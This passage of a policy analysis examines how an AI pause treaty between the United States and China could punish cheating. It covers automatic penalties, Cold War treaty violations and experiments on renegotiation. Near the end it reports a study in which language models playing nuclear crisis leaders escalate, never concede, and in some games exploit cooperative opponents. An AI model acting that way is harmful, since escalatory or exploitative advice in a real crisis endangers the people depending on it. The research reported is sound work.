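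A similar rule for AI could make the limit on American companies lapse 30 days after a finding that China had breached the agreement, unless Congress voted to keep it. Punishment would then be the default, and those who wanted to forgive the breach would have to assemble a majority. Unlike UN sanctions, this punishment would not depend on other countries to enforce it. But somebody would still have to make the finding, and the Europeans' six-year wait suggests that a government reluctant to punish would delay it.

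### A lock that needs no one to turn it

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, took the idea of automatic punishment further. They use "restraint" in a different sense, for a promise by the United States not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. Without such a promise, China or Russia might attack before the United States gained that lead. Under automatic degradation, one of their more speculative proposals, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of the United States' own important assets if there were credible evidence that it had broken its promise by launching a first strike. Their toy example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres.

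They compare this to the Iran snapback, which also imposes a punishment when it receives a particular signal. The penalty falls on the state that made the promise, so the victim doesn't have to be willing to hurt itself. Under an AI pause, each state could put a lock on its own data centres that would shut some of them down for a year if the state exceeded the limit. This would work like penance, except that the violator couldn't refuse it.

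Patell and Guest were unsure whether anyone should be able to stop the mechanism. A state with a decisive lead may find a way to use any override, but without one a false alarm could be disastrous. A rival could also forge the evidence to switch off an innocent state's data centres, and heavier penalties would make each state worry more about this.

If the two governments could jointly cancel the punishment, the original problem would return, since both might want to cancel it after a real breach. A better design would let a technical panel cancel the punishment only if it found that no breach had taken place. The panel would not decide whether punishing a real breach was worthwhile.

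Another possibility is to allow an override but attach a penalty to using it. The economist Susanne Lohmann extended Rogoff's argument this way in 1992. In her model, society does best if the government can overrule its central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so, and in an emergency the banker gives way before the government has to overrule him. In the earlier example, the government gains 2 by calling off a year of racing after a false alarm but only 1.1 after a real breach, because a false alarm leaves no lead to worry about. If the penalty is 1.8, and the accused state offers nothing in return for an override, the government will use it only when it thinks the chance of a real breach is below about 22%. It would always override if the penalty were 1, and never if it were above 2. Nobody could set a political penalty that precisely, but requiring a public vote in Congress would at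 least discourage casual use.

A state could also get around locks on existing machines by building new AI systems without them, or new data centres that the mechanism didn't control. Patell and Guest suggest that detecting such a project could trigger the lock, though they see serious technical obstacles. They also think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

### Who in Washington, and who in Beijing?

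An agency inside the executive branch could do the technical work. The Commerce Department already controls exports of advanced chips, and the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon. Patell and Guest suggest using that committee to reaffirm American commitments. But its members answer to the administration, and a president who wanted to forgive China could usually overrule them. A violator would therefore try to predict what the president would do, whatever the committee recommended.

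Congress is harder to overrule, because the president can't remove its members. It has pressed presidents over Soviet cheating, as in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar that the next section describes. It could pass the kind of lapsing limit described above and then do nothing, which is easier for Congress than acting. Repealing the law would take both houses and probably the president.

Congress also has to know about the breach. According to Patell and Guest, a president can, in extraordinary circumstances, tell only eight senior members about a covert operation. He can still withhold it from the rest of the intelligence committees after 180 days by declaring that the circumstances persist. Those rules apply only to American operations, and Patell and Guest want to tighten them for other reasons. But a president who could withhold evidence of a Chinese training run in the same way could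 forgive the breach without anyone objecting. The law would have to require the intelligence agencies to report such evidence directly to the committees.

China has no obvious counterpart. The National People's Congress has never voted down a proposal at its annual session, and the ministries that regulate AI answer to the Communist Party's leaders. The Central Military Commission has real power, but Xi Jinping chairs it. Xi could revoke any mandate he gave with few visible consequences, and foreigners might never learn that he had given one.

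Public anger may be a partial substitute. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that when China's leaders allow nationalist protests, they make it harder for themselves to back down. They let students march on the American embassy in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented protests in 2001, when they wanted a settlement after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. By Weiss's reasoning, Americans who know that Beijing can stop protests should take seriously the ones it allows. But the leaders would decide whether to allow protests only after a breach, and a deterrent has to be in place beforehand.

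If only the United States can delegate the decision, its threat to resume the race would be binding, while China's would depend on Xi. This imbalance might not matter if Xi were himself unforgiving. But an American government considering a breach would have to judge his temperament instead of reading a statute, and it would know that his successor might be different.

### When the agent is too willing

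An agent who resists forgiving a real breach will also be quicker to punish one that never happened. In the example, let q be the agent's estimate of the probability of a breach. Racing for a year is worth 18 − qk and carrying on is worth 20 − 10qk, so the agent races when q is above 2/(9k).

With the alarm rates from the section on short races, an alarm raises a 10% suspicion to 53%, and a 1% suspicion to 9%. The agent with k = 0.5 races when q is above 44%, so it would act on the alarm in the first case and ignore it in the second. A state with a record of good behaviour could therefore cheat at little risk. An agent with k = 3 races when q is above about 7%, so it would act in both cases, but it would also start a needless race about every 20 years. Rogoff's warning applies here too. The government needs an agent somewhat less forgiving than itself, but a fanatic would do it more harm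 than the occasional unpunished breach.

Two hawkish agents would be even more dangerous, because each would punish the other's response to a false alarm. Forgiving governments could resolve the mistake in a phone call if they still had the authority to act on what they agreed.

An unforgiving agent may also be the wrong one to end the punishment. After a year of racing, it can say that the violator is still hiding something, and it may be right. But its budget and influence will also have grown, as will the revenues of the companies that support it. The Iran snapback has the same flaw. A single permanent member of the Security Council could bring the sanctions back, but lifting them again takes a new resolution, which any of the five can veto. A mandate to race would need the opposite rule, with the limit returning on a fixed date unless Congress voted to keep racing. China would have to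 trust Congress to let the limit return after the United States had caught China cheating and raced against it for a year.

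## What did states do when they caught a treaty partner cheating?

Most governments that catch a treaty partner cheating have to choose a response themselves, while they still want other things from the violator. In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, the strategist Fred Iklé complained that people planning arms control had neglected this choice while they worked out how to detect breaches. He argued that a government that expects to be caught will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He had made the same case at the research organisation RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960).

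*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reviews the obstacles Iklé saw to punishing a breach. The victim may have long-term plans that seem more promising than punishing a past breach. World opinion won't do much, partly because "memory is so short". International organisations could help keep up the pressure, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses. The public has to find the evidence authoritative and impartial before it will support a response that requires sacrifice. Sanctions work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones.

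Iklé thought political and economic sanctions would fail without military measures. The victim could restore its position by building the weapons it had given up, but he doubted that this would deter much cheating, because the violator gains if the victim responds slowly and otherwise ends up no worse off than if there had never been a treaty.

Resuming the race is a restorative measure of this kind. In the running example it deters well, because the agreement is worth 2 a year to the violator and mutual racing is worth 0. If mutual racing were worth 1.9, the violator would lose only 0.1 a year when the agreement ended, and grim trigger would deter only states whose δ is at least 0.91. Iklé's pessimism therefore fits a treaty that the violator never valued much, but two governments that both feared an AI race would have more to lose.

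Iklé wanted the victim of a breach to arm faster than it would have without a treaty, in order to deter states that didn't value the treaty. He admitted that this required a "double sacrifice", because the victim would have to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race. Eight months after his article appeared, the Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear tests. The best-documented test of his argument came in the 1980s and concerned a radar.

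### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles. American officials hoped that neither side would strike first if both remained vulnerable to retaliation.

The negotiators paid special attention to the large radars that would track incoming warheads, because a country could stockpile interceptor missiles in secret but could not hide a large radar from satellites. The Soviet Union needed five to seven years to build one. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they would be less useful for defending the interior. Radars that tracked satellites were exempt. The United States had first asked for the right to approve large radars built for such purposes, then only for advance notice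 of them, but the Soviet negotiators refused both.

In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) estimate in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that construction had begun a year or two earlier. The nearest border was more than 700 kilometres to the south, and the radar faced north-east, across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. One of its two buildings was 270 feet tall and 500 feet long.

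The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites, which would have made it legal. But its antenna pointed at the horizon, where missiles would first appear, and it would rarely have had a satellite in view. Soviet officials knew the explanation was false. In an internal note, Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward.

Former Soviet officials have said that the radar was meant to close a gap in the country's early-warning network. A legal site near Norilsk, in the far north, would have closed it too, but building on permafrost would have been difficult and expensive. The officials also said that the government expected the United States to find the radar quickly and treat it as a technical violation. If so, Soviet leaders expected to be caught and cheated anyway because they didn't expect a serious response, as Iklé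 had warned.

American officials agreed that the radar broke the treaty but disagreed about how much it mattered. Some in the Pentagon thought the Soviet Union had chosen the site so that the radar could direct a nationwide missile defence. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* quoted Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, as doubting the value of a defence that depended on a few exposed radars. The Federation of American Scientists had argued in 1984 that even if all the charges of Soviet cheating were true, the violations would have little strategic importance.

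### Six years of complaints

The Reagan administration raised the radar in the two countries' compliance commission but made no progress. In January 1984 it told Congress that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty. A year later it called the radar a violation without qualification, and in December 1985 it added that the radar and other activities suggested the Soviet Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory.

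By then the Soviet government had a complaint of its own. The United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large modern ones. Neither site was on American territory, let alone along its edge. American officials answered that both stations were older than the treaty, which allowed modernisation. Soviet officials replied that these were new radars in forbidden places. The wording of Article VI gives the complaint some force, though the United States had not hidden what the radars were for.

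From October 1985, Soviet diplomats offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work at the other two sites. The United States refused. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and other officials signed an internal memorandum of November 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, which repeated the complaint about Thule and set out what to offer next. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would remove the Krasnoyarsk radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

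In the late summer of 1987 the Soviet government let three American congressmen visit the site. They thought it was an early-warning radar, badly suited to tracking satellites or directing a missile defence, but said it was too far from completion to count as a violation. A comment in the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. In October the Soviet government announced that it had stopped construction.

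Meanwhile the United States had made a threat and failed to carry it out. Reagan declared in March 1987 that compliance with existing agreements was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones. In December, while the radar was still standing, he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

### Giving up the SALT II limits

The administration's main response to Soviet cheating involved the SALT II treaty, not the radar specifically. The two countries had signed the treaty in 1979, but the Senate never approved it. Although Reagan called it fatally flawed, from 1982 he kept to its limits on missiles and bombers as long as the Soviet Union did the same.

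His administration then accused the Soviet Union of breaking SALT II as well. In June 1985 Reagan told the Pentagon to work out proportionate responses to Soviet violations, an exercise officials called RSVP ("Response to Soviet Violations Policy"). On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT II limits. The Pentagon and the arms control agency had recommended this, and the State Department had opposed it. In November the United States went over one of the limits by putting cruise missiles on one more bomber.

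This was a mild form of racing. Reagan promised that, unless the threat grew, the United States would not deploy more missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union, or more warheads on ballistic missiles. He also continued the weapons programmes he already wanted, including the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defence research programme. The Soviet Union lost the benefit of limits that Reagan had never liked, but both countries became freer to build, and the radar remained in place.

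### The meeting of July 1988

The ABM Treaty required a review every five years, and one was due by October 1988. On 6 July Reagan met his advisers to decide whether to declare the radar a "material breach". Under the law of treaties, this would have entitled the United States to suspend or end the treaty. Twenty senators had written to urge him to do so.

The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* show how hard it was to find a punishment that the United States wanted to carry out. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, wanted to declare the Soviet breach at the review and choose a response later. Edwin Meese, the attorney general, compared the Soviet Union to a burglar who climbs in through a window and has still committed a crime even if he climbs back out.

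John Whitehead of the State Department thought the pressure was already working, since construction had stopped. He also warned that the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States to break out of the treaty. The arms negotiator Max Kampelman said that "material breach" were magic words that signalled an intention to withdraw, and that as far as he knew nobody wanted to withdraw. Another negotiator, Paul Nitze, said the declaration would have no practical consequences. Robert Herres, speaking for the military chiefs, didn't think an unfinished radar could be a material breach.

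Only William Graham, the president's science adviser, openly opposed the treaty itself. He thought ending it would be a gain, because it held the United States back more than the Soviet Union. He also believed that the prospect of unrestricted American research would scare the Soviet leaders into taking the radar down. Most of the others thought ending the treaty would be a loss, so they had little to threaten the Soviet Union with.

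Before the meeting, Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, had already told the president in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. His staff members Heiser, Tobey and Linhard pointed out more bluntly in *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard* that if reporters asked what the United States would do about a material breach, "we currently have no response". For a future response, they suggested keeping some missile submarines that Congress had encouraged the administration to retire.

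Reagan put off the decision. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* (1988), he instructed the American delegation to say that the two sides could not conclude START, a planned treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, while the radar existed. If the Soviet side wouldn't dismantle it, the delegation was to warn that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach. The delegation was also to refuse any trade for Thule and Fylingdales. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to demolish the buildings and blow up their foundations.

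The possibility of a declaration may have had some effect. Later in July the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov offered to dismantle the radar and didn't repeat the demand about Thule and Fylingdales. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* attributed the offer to news of the American debate. But Karpov still said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and in September Gorbachev still wanted a promise that neither country would leave the ABM Treaty. Gorbachev also suggested turning the site into an international space centre.

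Reagan never declared the material breach. Two days before he left office in January 1989, he wrote in his diary that there was no time left to do it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

### The furniture factory

In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to the new president, George H. W. Bush, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, as big as the Egyptian pyramids, had been "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. His claim that the leadership had needed four years to discover the truth is hard to believe, given Katayev's note and the memorandum Shevardnadze himself had signed in 1987.

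The Soviet Union was slow to dismantle the radar. By 1990 the Bush administration had privately decided to sign START if the Soviets made reasonable progress on the dismantling. The two countries signed in July 1991, while part of the radar was still standing. That November the Senate warned that it would take the radar into account when deciding whether to approve START.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia asked to turn the remaining buildings into a furniture factory, and the United States agreed in principle. By February 1993, demolition had reduced the taller building from 19 storeys to five. Satellite photographs from 2017 show that the rest was gone.

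### Did the Soviet Union get away with it?

The United States did little to punish the breach. Reagan's advisers all agreed that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, and in 1987 the House of Representatives voted unanimously to support that finding. Yet the United States stayed in the treaty, never declared a material breach and imposed no penalty for the radar in particular. It also signed the INF Treaty when that was ready. It made START depend on resolving the radar dispute, but START wasn't ready until 1991, so the United States gave up little by linking the two.

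But the Soviet Union gained nothing from its breach. It paid for an enormous radar that never went into operation, publicly admitted that it had broken the treaty, and still had a gap in its early-warning network. The money would have been better spent on a legal radar at Norilsk. The United States got roughly what it had demanded and kept the treaty.

Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and the rest to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and more control over his own military. They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, and generally doubt that states can enforce arms control, which makes their praise for diplomacy here somewhat more credible. But we can't separate the two causes from a single case. American pressure achieved nothing under Gorbachev's predecessors, and Gorbachev defended the radar for four years.

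Another possible cause is fear of American missile defences, as Graham had hoped. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, examined Soviet documents and concluded that the Strategic Defense Initiative worried Soviet leaders but was not decisive in advancing arms control negotiations. His finding doesn't settle why they dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it makes it harder to argue that they did so because of the prospect of an arms race.

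Deterrence depended on what the Soviet leaders expected in 1979, when they reportedly decided to build the radar. They could not have foreseen Gorbachev, and they expected Washington to let the matter go. So the policy ended the breach but had failed to prevent it.

The United States also had time to complain year after year, because the radar was harmless and gave the violator no benefit until it was finished. In 1988 the CIA thought that repairs alone would take three or four years.

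### A missile that Russia would not admit to

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspections under it ended in 2001. In July 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had tested a forbidden cruise missile. American officials later said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. According to Russia Matters, the State Department repeated the finding in its next three annual reports. Russia first denied that the missile existed and later said its range was too short to break the treaty. Like the Soviet Union before it, Russia made countercharges, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

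Some Americans wanted to leave the treaty at once. The Carnegie Endowment proposed in 2014 that the United States instead get better at detecting and tracking cruise missiles in eastern Europe. That would have reduced what Russia gained from its breach and kept the treaty's limits in place. The Obama administration said in 2015 that it was considering economic and military responses, but took none in public.

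In December 2017 the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies and began missile research that the INF Treaty allowed. It announced in October 2018 that it would leave the treaty, and did so on 2 August 2019, five years after the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating it. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

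This comes closer than the Krasnoyarsk case to carrying out a threat to race. But the United States had another reason to leave the treaty. China had never joined and had built many missiles of this kind, and American commanders wanted some of their own in Asia. Leaving therefore partly benefited the victim of the cheating, which made it easier.

The American withdrawal from the INF Treaty did little to punish Russia, which kept its missile and no longer had to pretend to comply. It mostly harmed America's European allies, who lived within the missile's range. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy such missiles in Europe, but NATO dismissed the promise because it believed that Russia had already deployed them. In August 2025 Russia said that it no longer considered itself bound by the promise.

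### Copying the violator

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to restart them. The United States formally accused Russia of noncompliance in January 2023. On 21 February Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but would keep to its numerical limits. He blamed Western support for Ukraine.

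This time the United States responded within weeks. In March it withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces because Russia had stopped providing its own. In June it stopped notifying Russia when it moved missiles and launchers, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It called these countermeasures proportionate, said it would reverse them if Russia returned to compliance, and kept to the limit on warheads.

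Responding quickly was easy here because the breach was public, so nobody had to interpret satellite photographs, and because withholding data doesn't require a new weapons programme. Both sides lost about equally, since each could see less of the other's forces. Matching the violator's breach in this way is the mild response described in the section on small breaches.

The U.S. response kept the dispute from growing, but Russia did not return to compliance with New START. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep to its limits.

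| Breach | Delay | American response | Who bore the cost | Did the violator comply again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Six months from discovery to public accusation | Complaints, and a link to START | Mainly the Soviet Union, which wasted a radar | Yes, six years after discovery |
| Alleged Soviet breaches of SALT II | About two years from accusation to response | Gave up its own promise to keep to the limits | Both, slightly | No |
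| Russian cruise missile | Five years from accusation to withdrawal | Left the INF Treaty and tested its own missile | Mostly European allies | No |
| Suspension of New START | Weeks | Withheld the same data and inspections | Both, about equally | No |

In each case the United States chose a response that did it little harm or even benefited it. It gave up limits that Reagan disliked, left a treaty that constrained it in Asia, and withheld data when it was no longer getting any in return. When the obvious punishment would have hurt the United States, as ending the ABM Treaty would have in 1988, it looked for another response. This roughly fits Farrell and Maskin's second condition, that a punishment survives renegotiation only if the victim does at least as well under it as under the agreement.

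That favors penance over a mutual race that both governments fear. But unlike penance, none of the American responses required the violator to give anything up while the United States gained, and none came with a date for returning to the old limits.

### What can so few cases show about AI?

If Krasnoyarsk, INF and New START count as three chances to restart an arms race, the victim took none of them within a year. Even if victims resumed racing within a year in 63% of cases, there would still be a 5% chance that none of three would do so. The cases also aren't independent, because in each one the United States considered itself the victim of a Soviet or Russian violation. They are weak evidence of how China would respond to an American breach.

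Breaches that a threat prevented don't appear in the record, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their own study. They chose four cases in which nobody now disputes that a violation took place: Germany after the First World War, Iraq, North Korea and Krasnoyarsk. Only Krasnoyarsk ended in peaceful compliance. They think the most important factor may be which side cares more. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing Germany's disarmament, while Germany badly wanted to rearm. In an AI race both governments would probably care a great deal, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about the Krasnoyarsk radar for most of the 1980s.

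Koch and colleagues also found that an agreement between two countries is easier to enforce than one among many. NATO governments agreed that the radar was illegal but weren't very worried about it, and Koch and colleagues doubt that those governments would have held out for six years if they had been parties to the treaty. This is a reason to limit an AI agreement to the United States and China.

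The delays in responding are harder to explain away. In Gan's main example, the leader's response window starts at a year and shrinks as the pause goes on. The Reagan administration needed six months just to publicly accuse the Soviet Union over a radar building the size of a cathedral. The Europeans waited six years before restoring sanctions on Iran. The victim of a breach of an AI agreement could move faster if it had decided on its response beforehand, but in 1988 the United States still had no response ready after almost five years of complaining about the radar.

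Patience would also be riskier with AI, because engineers learn something even from a half-finished training run, whereas a half-built radar can't detect anything. The ABM negotiators had limited the part of a missile defence that took longest to build, so that a breach would be visible years before it was dangerous. An AI agreement could try to do the same by limiting the construction of large data centres as well as the training done inside them. Inspectors might then find a violation while the data centre was still being built. This would help much less if the two countries could keep adding chips to the data centres they already had.

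## What happens in experiments when players can talk after a breach?

Experiments can test whether the chance to talk after a breach affects cheating, because the experimenter decides who may talk and when. The history of arms control can't show what a violator would have done if its victim had been unable to negotiate afterwards. Renegotiation theory predicts that players who can talk after a breach will forgive it, so more of them will cheat in the first place.

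Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested this on 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University. Each student played 20 rounds of a two-period game, with a new partner each round. In the first period, both players earned 60 if both chose High, which stands for a high price in a cartel. A player who undercut a partner choosing High could earn 114, and the partner lost 24. In the second period, each player earned 120 if both chose High, 90 if both chose Medium and 30 if both chose Low.

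A cheater therefore gained 54 in the first period and lost 90 in the second if the pair then played Low instead of High. The threat to play Low was strong enough to deter cheating, but carrying it out hurt both players equally, much like resuming a race. The cheater also could not do penance, because both players ranked High above Medium and Medium above Low. If they could talk between the periods, they should have agreed on High whatever had happened, so the threat should have failed.

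### More forgiveness and more cooperation

Players could not communicate for the first ten rounds, and cooperation collapsed. By round 10, 86% of players chose Low in the first period and 4% chose High. One group still could not communicate after that, and its cooperation did not improve. The other four groups could communicate from round 11.

| What players could say | Victims who chose High after their partner cheated | First-period choices of High |
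|---|---|---|
| A proposal for the first period, from a menu | 9% | Almost none by round 20 |
| The same, plus a proposal for the second period that could include a punishment | 33% | 12% in round 20 |
| Anything, but only before the first period | 45% | Fell, then recovered to 72% in round 20 |
| Anything, before each period | 65% | The highest of all, with no decline |

As the theory predicted, victims were more likely to forgive a breach when they could talk after it. In rounds 16 to 20, 75% of these victims went back to High, compared with 39% of those who could chat only beforehand. As a result, players in the group that could talk between periods earned more if they broke an agreement than if they kept it. The difference was 10 in rounds 11 and 12, and 35 in rounds 15 and 16.

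But the theory was wrong about what would follow. The group with the weakest financial punishments of the four cooperated most.

### What did they write to each other?

After one player had cheated, somebody proposed a return to High in 89% of the conversations. Both players then chose High in 64% of those cases, compared with 14% when nobody proposed it. Cheaters apologised in nearly half of the conversations and offered an excuse in almost as many.

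Talking probably helped because forgiveness was risky. A victim who chose High earned 120 if the partner did the same but only 4 otherwise. If the victim expected the partner to choose either High or Medium, High was the better choice only if the victim thought the partner was at least 78% likely to choose it. Some victims who didn't forgive may have been cautious rather than angry.

Most victims also told the cheater off. They did so in 73% of cases, often with swear words that the instructions had asked them to avoid. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Cooper and Kühn think these rebukes explain why cooperation survived. A player who hates being told off has a reason not to cheat, even if the victim then forgives them. Unlike the usual punishments, a rebuke doesn't hurt the victim, who can deliver it while negotiating a return to cooperation.

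The evidence that fear of a rebuke deters cheating is indirect. Of the 76 students who could talk between periods, 56 never received a rebuke, and they broke only 2% of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49% overall and 52% after their first rebuke, so the rebukes did not reform them. The explanation assumes that the 56 feared a rebuke, but they may just have been honest people. Comparing the two groups also exaggerates the contrast, because the students who received rebukes were mostly the ones who had cheated.

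A large honest majority can keep cooperation high among students who change partners every round. In an agreement between two AI powers, each side has only one partner, and if that partner behaves like the dishonest minority, the honesty of everyone else doesn't help. American diplomats complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years, with little visible effect for most of that time.

### Threats that were too small

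Among the students who could chat only before the first period, receiving an explicit threat to answer cheating with Low reduced the chance of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. Such threats appeared in 14% of their conversations, but in only 2% of the opening conversations of students who knew they could talk again later. Perhaps those students realised they would find the threat hard to carry out, or felt they didn't need it.

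The students who chose from a menu of messages made many threats, but 90% of them threatened only Medium. That would have reduced the cheater's second-period earnings from 120 to 90, a loss of 30, while cheating gained 54. The threats didn't work, players stopped making them, and cooperation disappeared. Governments writing an agreement on AI restraint could make the same mistake if they choose a punishment they are comfortable announcing without checking that it outweighs the gain from a breach.

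### An experiment that went the other way

Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, used a two-stage game in which players could sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. Players could send messages only before the game in one treatment, and also between the stages in the other. Messages sent before the game increased cooperation, but significantly less when the players knew they could talk again, as the theory predicts.

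Cooper and Kühn suggest that the two experiments had different results because Andersson and Wengström limited what players could say, so a victim couldn't rebuke a cheater. They tested this by adding a second message, sent after the first period, to their own menu treatment, and cooperation didn't change. The benefit of talking after a breach therefore seems to depend on free conversation, but limiting the messages didn't reproduce the harm that Andersson and Wengström found.

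An experiment also gave little support to two odd predictions that renegotiation theory makes about treaties, that cooperation rises with its cost and that the number of cooperators doesn't depend on the size of the group. In the example from Barrett's model in the section on compensation, doubling the cost of each country's cuts would raise the treaty's maximum membership from six to 11, and the number of other countries in the world would make no difference. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* tested both predictions in an experiment that closely followed the model's assumptions.

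### Do people always renegotiate when they can?

The theory assumes that two parties will drop a punishment whenever both would gain. Zhang found something close to this in a contract experiment where parties could enforce a remedy for breach at no cost. Nearly all the parties tried to renegotiate and most succeeded, whatever the remedy was.

People seem less predictable when they have only a promise to rely on, as two states would. Krupka, Leider and Jiang studied a game based on trust in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*. Most players made promises and largely kept them, even at a cost to themselves. Many never tried to renegotiate, although they had nothing to lose strategically by trying. When players renegotiated successfully, they became more trustworthy.

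In Krupka and colleagues' theory, a successful renegotiation strengthens the norm of keeping promises and a rejected one weakens it. If that also holds between governments, a victim that forgives on agreed terms may lose less deterrence than the formal models imply. But a player who asks to change a promise before breaking it has behaved much better than a state that asks for forgiveness because its rival discovered the breach.

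### Forgiveness without any talking

Players can be forgiving even when they can't communicate. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their choices, in some treatments as often as one time in eight. A player who saw the other defect couldn't tell whether the defection was intentional.

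Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, in that they did not retaliate for the first defection. Many were also forgiving, in that they tried to return to cooperation after punishing. The experiment shows that people can sustain cooperation without punishing every apparent breach. It can't show whether renegotiation weakens cooperation, because the players had no way to renegotiate.

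Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared players who saw each other's actions perfectly with players who saw only noisy signals. Cooperation persisted in every treatment. The players with noisy signals used more lenient strategies, which limited the damage from the noise.

Leniency makes sense when alarms are unreliable. At the alarm rates used in the section on short races, a single alarm is ten times as likely from a state that is cheating as from one that is not, and alarms in two consecutive years are 100 times as likely from a state that cheats in both years as from one that cheats in neither. But a state that expects its rival to wait for the second alarm can cheat for a year without being punished, and a year of secret AI training could matter much more than a round of cheating in a laboratory game.

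### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play crisis games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of different models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each side declared an intention and separately chose an action that could differ from it. Neither side saw the other's choices until the turn was over.

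Payne concluded that conflict sped up when each side found the other's threats credible. That would be bad for an AI agreement that relies on credible threats, but the conclusion depends on the three games in which a model played itself. Two copies of Claude, whose threats were highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of Gemini, whose threats had low credibility, reached it on turn 1. Two copies of GPT-5.2, whose threats were highly credible like Claude's, played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. With one game per pairing, we can't tell whether credibility made escalation faster or slower.

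Across all the games, threats rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

The record of GPT-5.2 is more relevant to forgiveness. In games without a deadline, it usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents learned to expect this and escalated, and it lost all four games against the other models. A government with a reputation for forgiving breaches might invite them in the same way. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply, sometimes after many turns of restraint, and won six out of eight. This resembles the effect of a low discount factor, but each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effects of the two.

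The game also differs from an AI agreement because one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so the players had no shared benefit to protect and no treaty to restore. Forgiving an attack just meant losing territory. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and willing to take risks, which may have encouraged escalation.

Language models may be poor stand-ins for officials. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Models also differ from one another. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Payne ran earlier with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players and retaliated against defectors. If governments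 come to rely on models for advice after a breach, the advice could depend on which company built them.

### From students to governments

The stakes in the experiments with people were tiny. Cooper and Kühn's students earned about $20 on average, and cheating on a partner gained a student about 42 cents. An insult from a stranger could easily outweigh that. It's much harder to believe that a government would give up a decisive lead in AI to avoid another government's angry words.

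Officials may also mind a rebuke less than students do. Cooper and Kühn point out that people in organisations may feel more responsible to their colleagues than to an outsider, and that most people who think lying is wrong make an exception for poker. People in intelligence services and weapons laboratories probably see their work as closer to poker. The students' rebukes were private, and a public accusation might hurt more because it could reduce other countries' trust in the violator.

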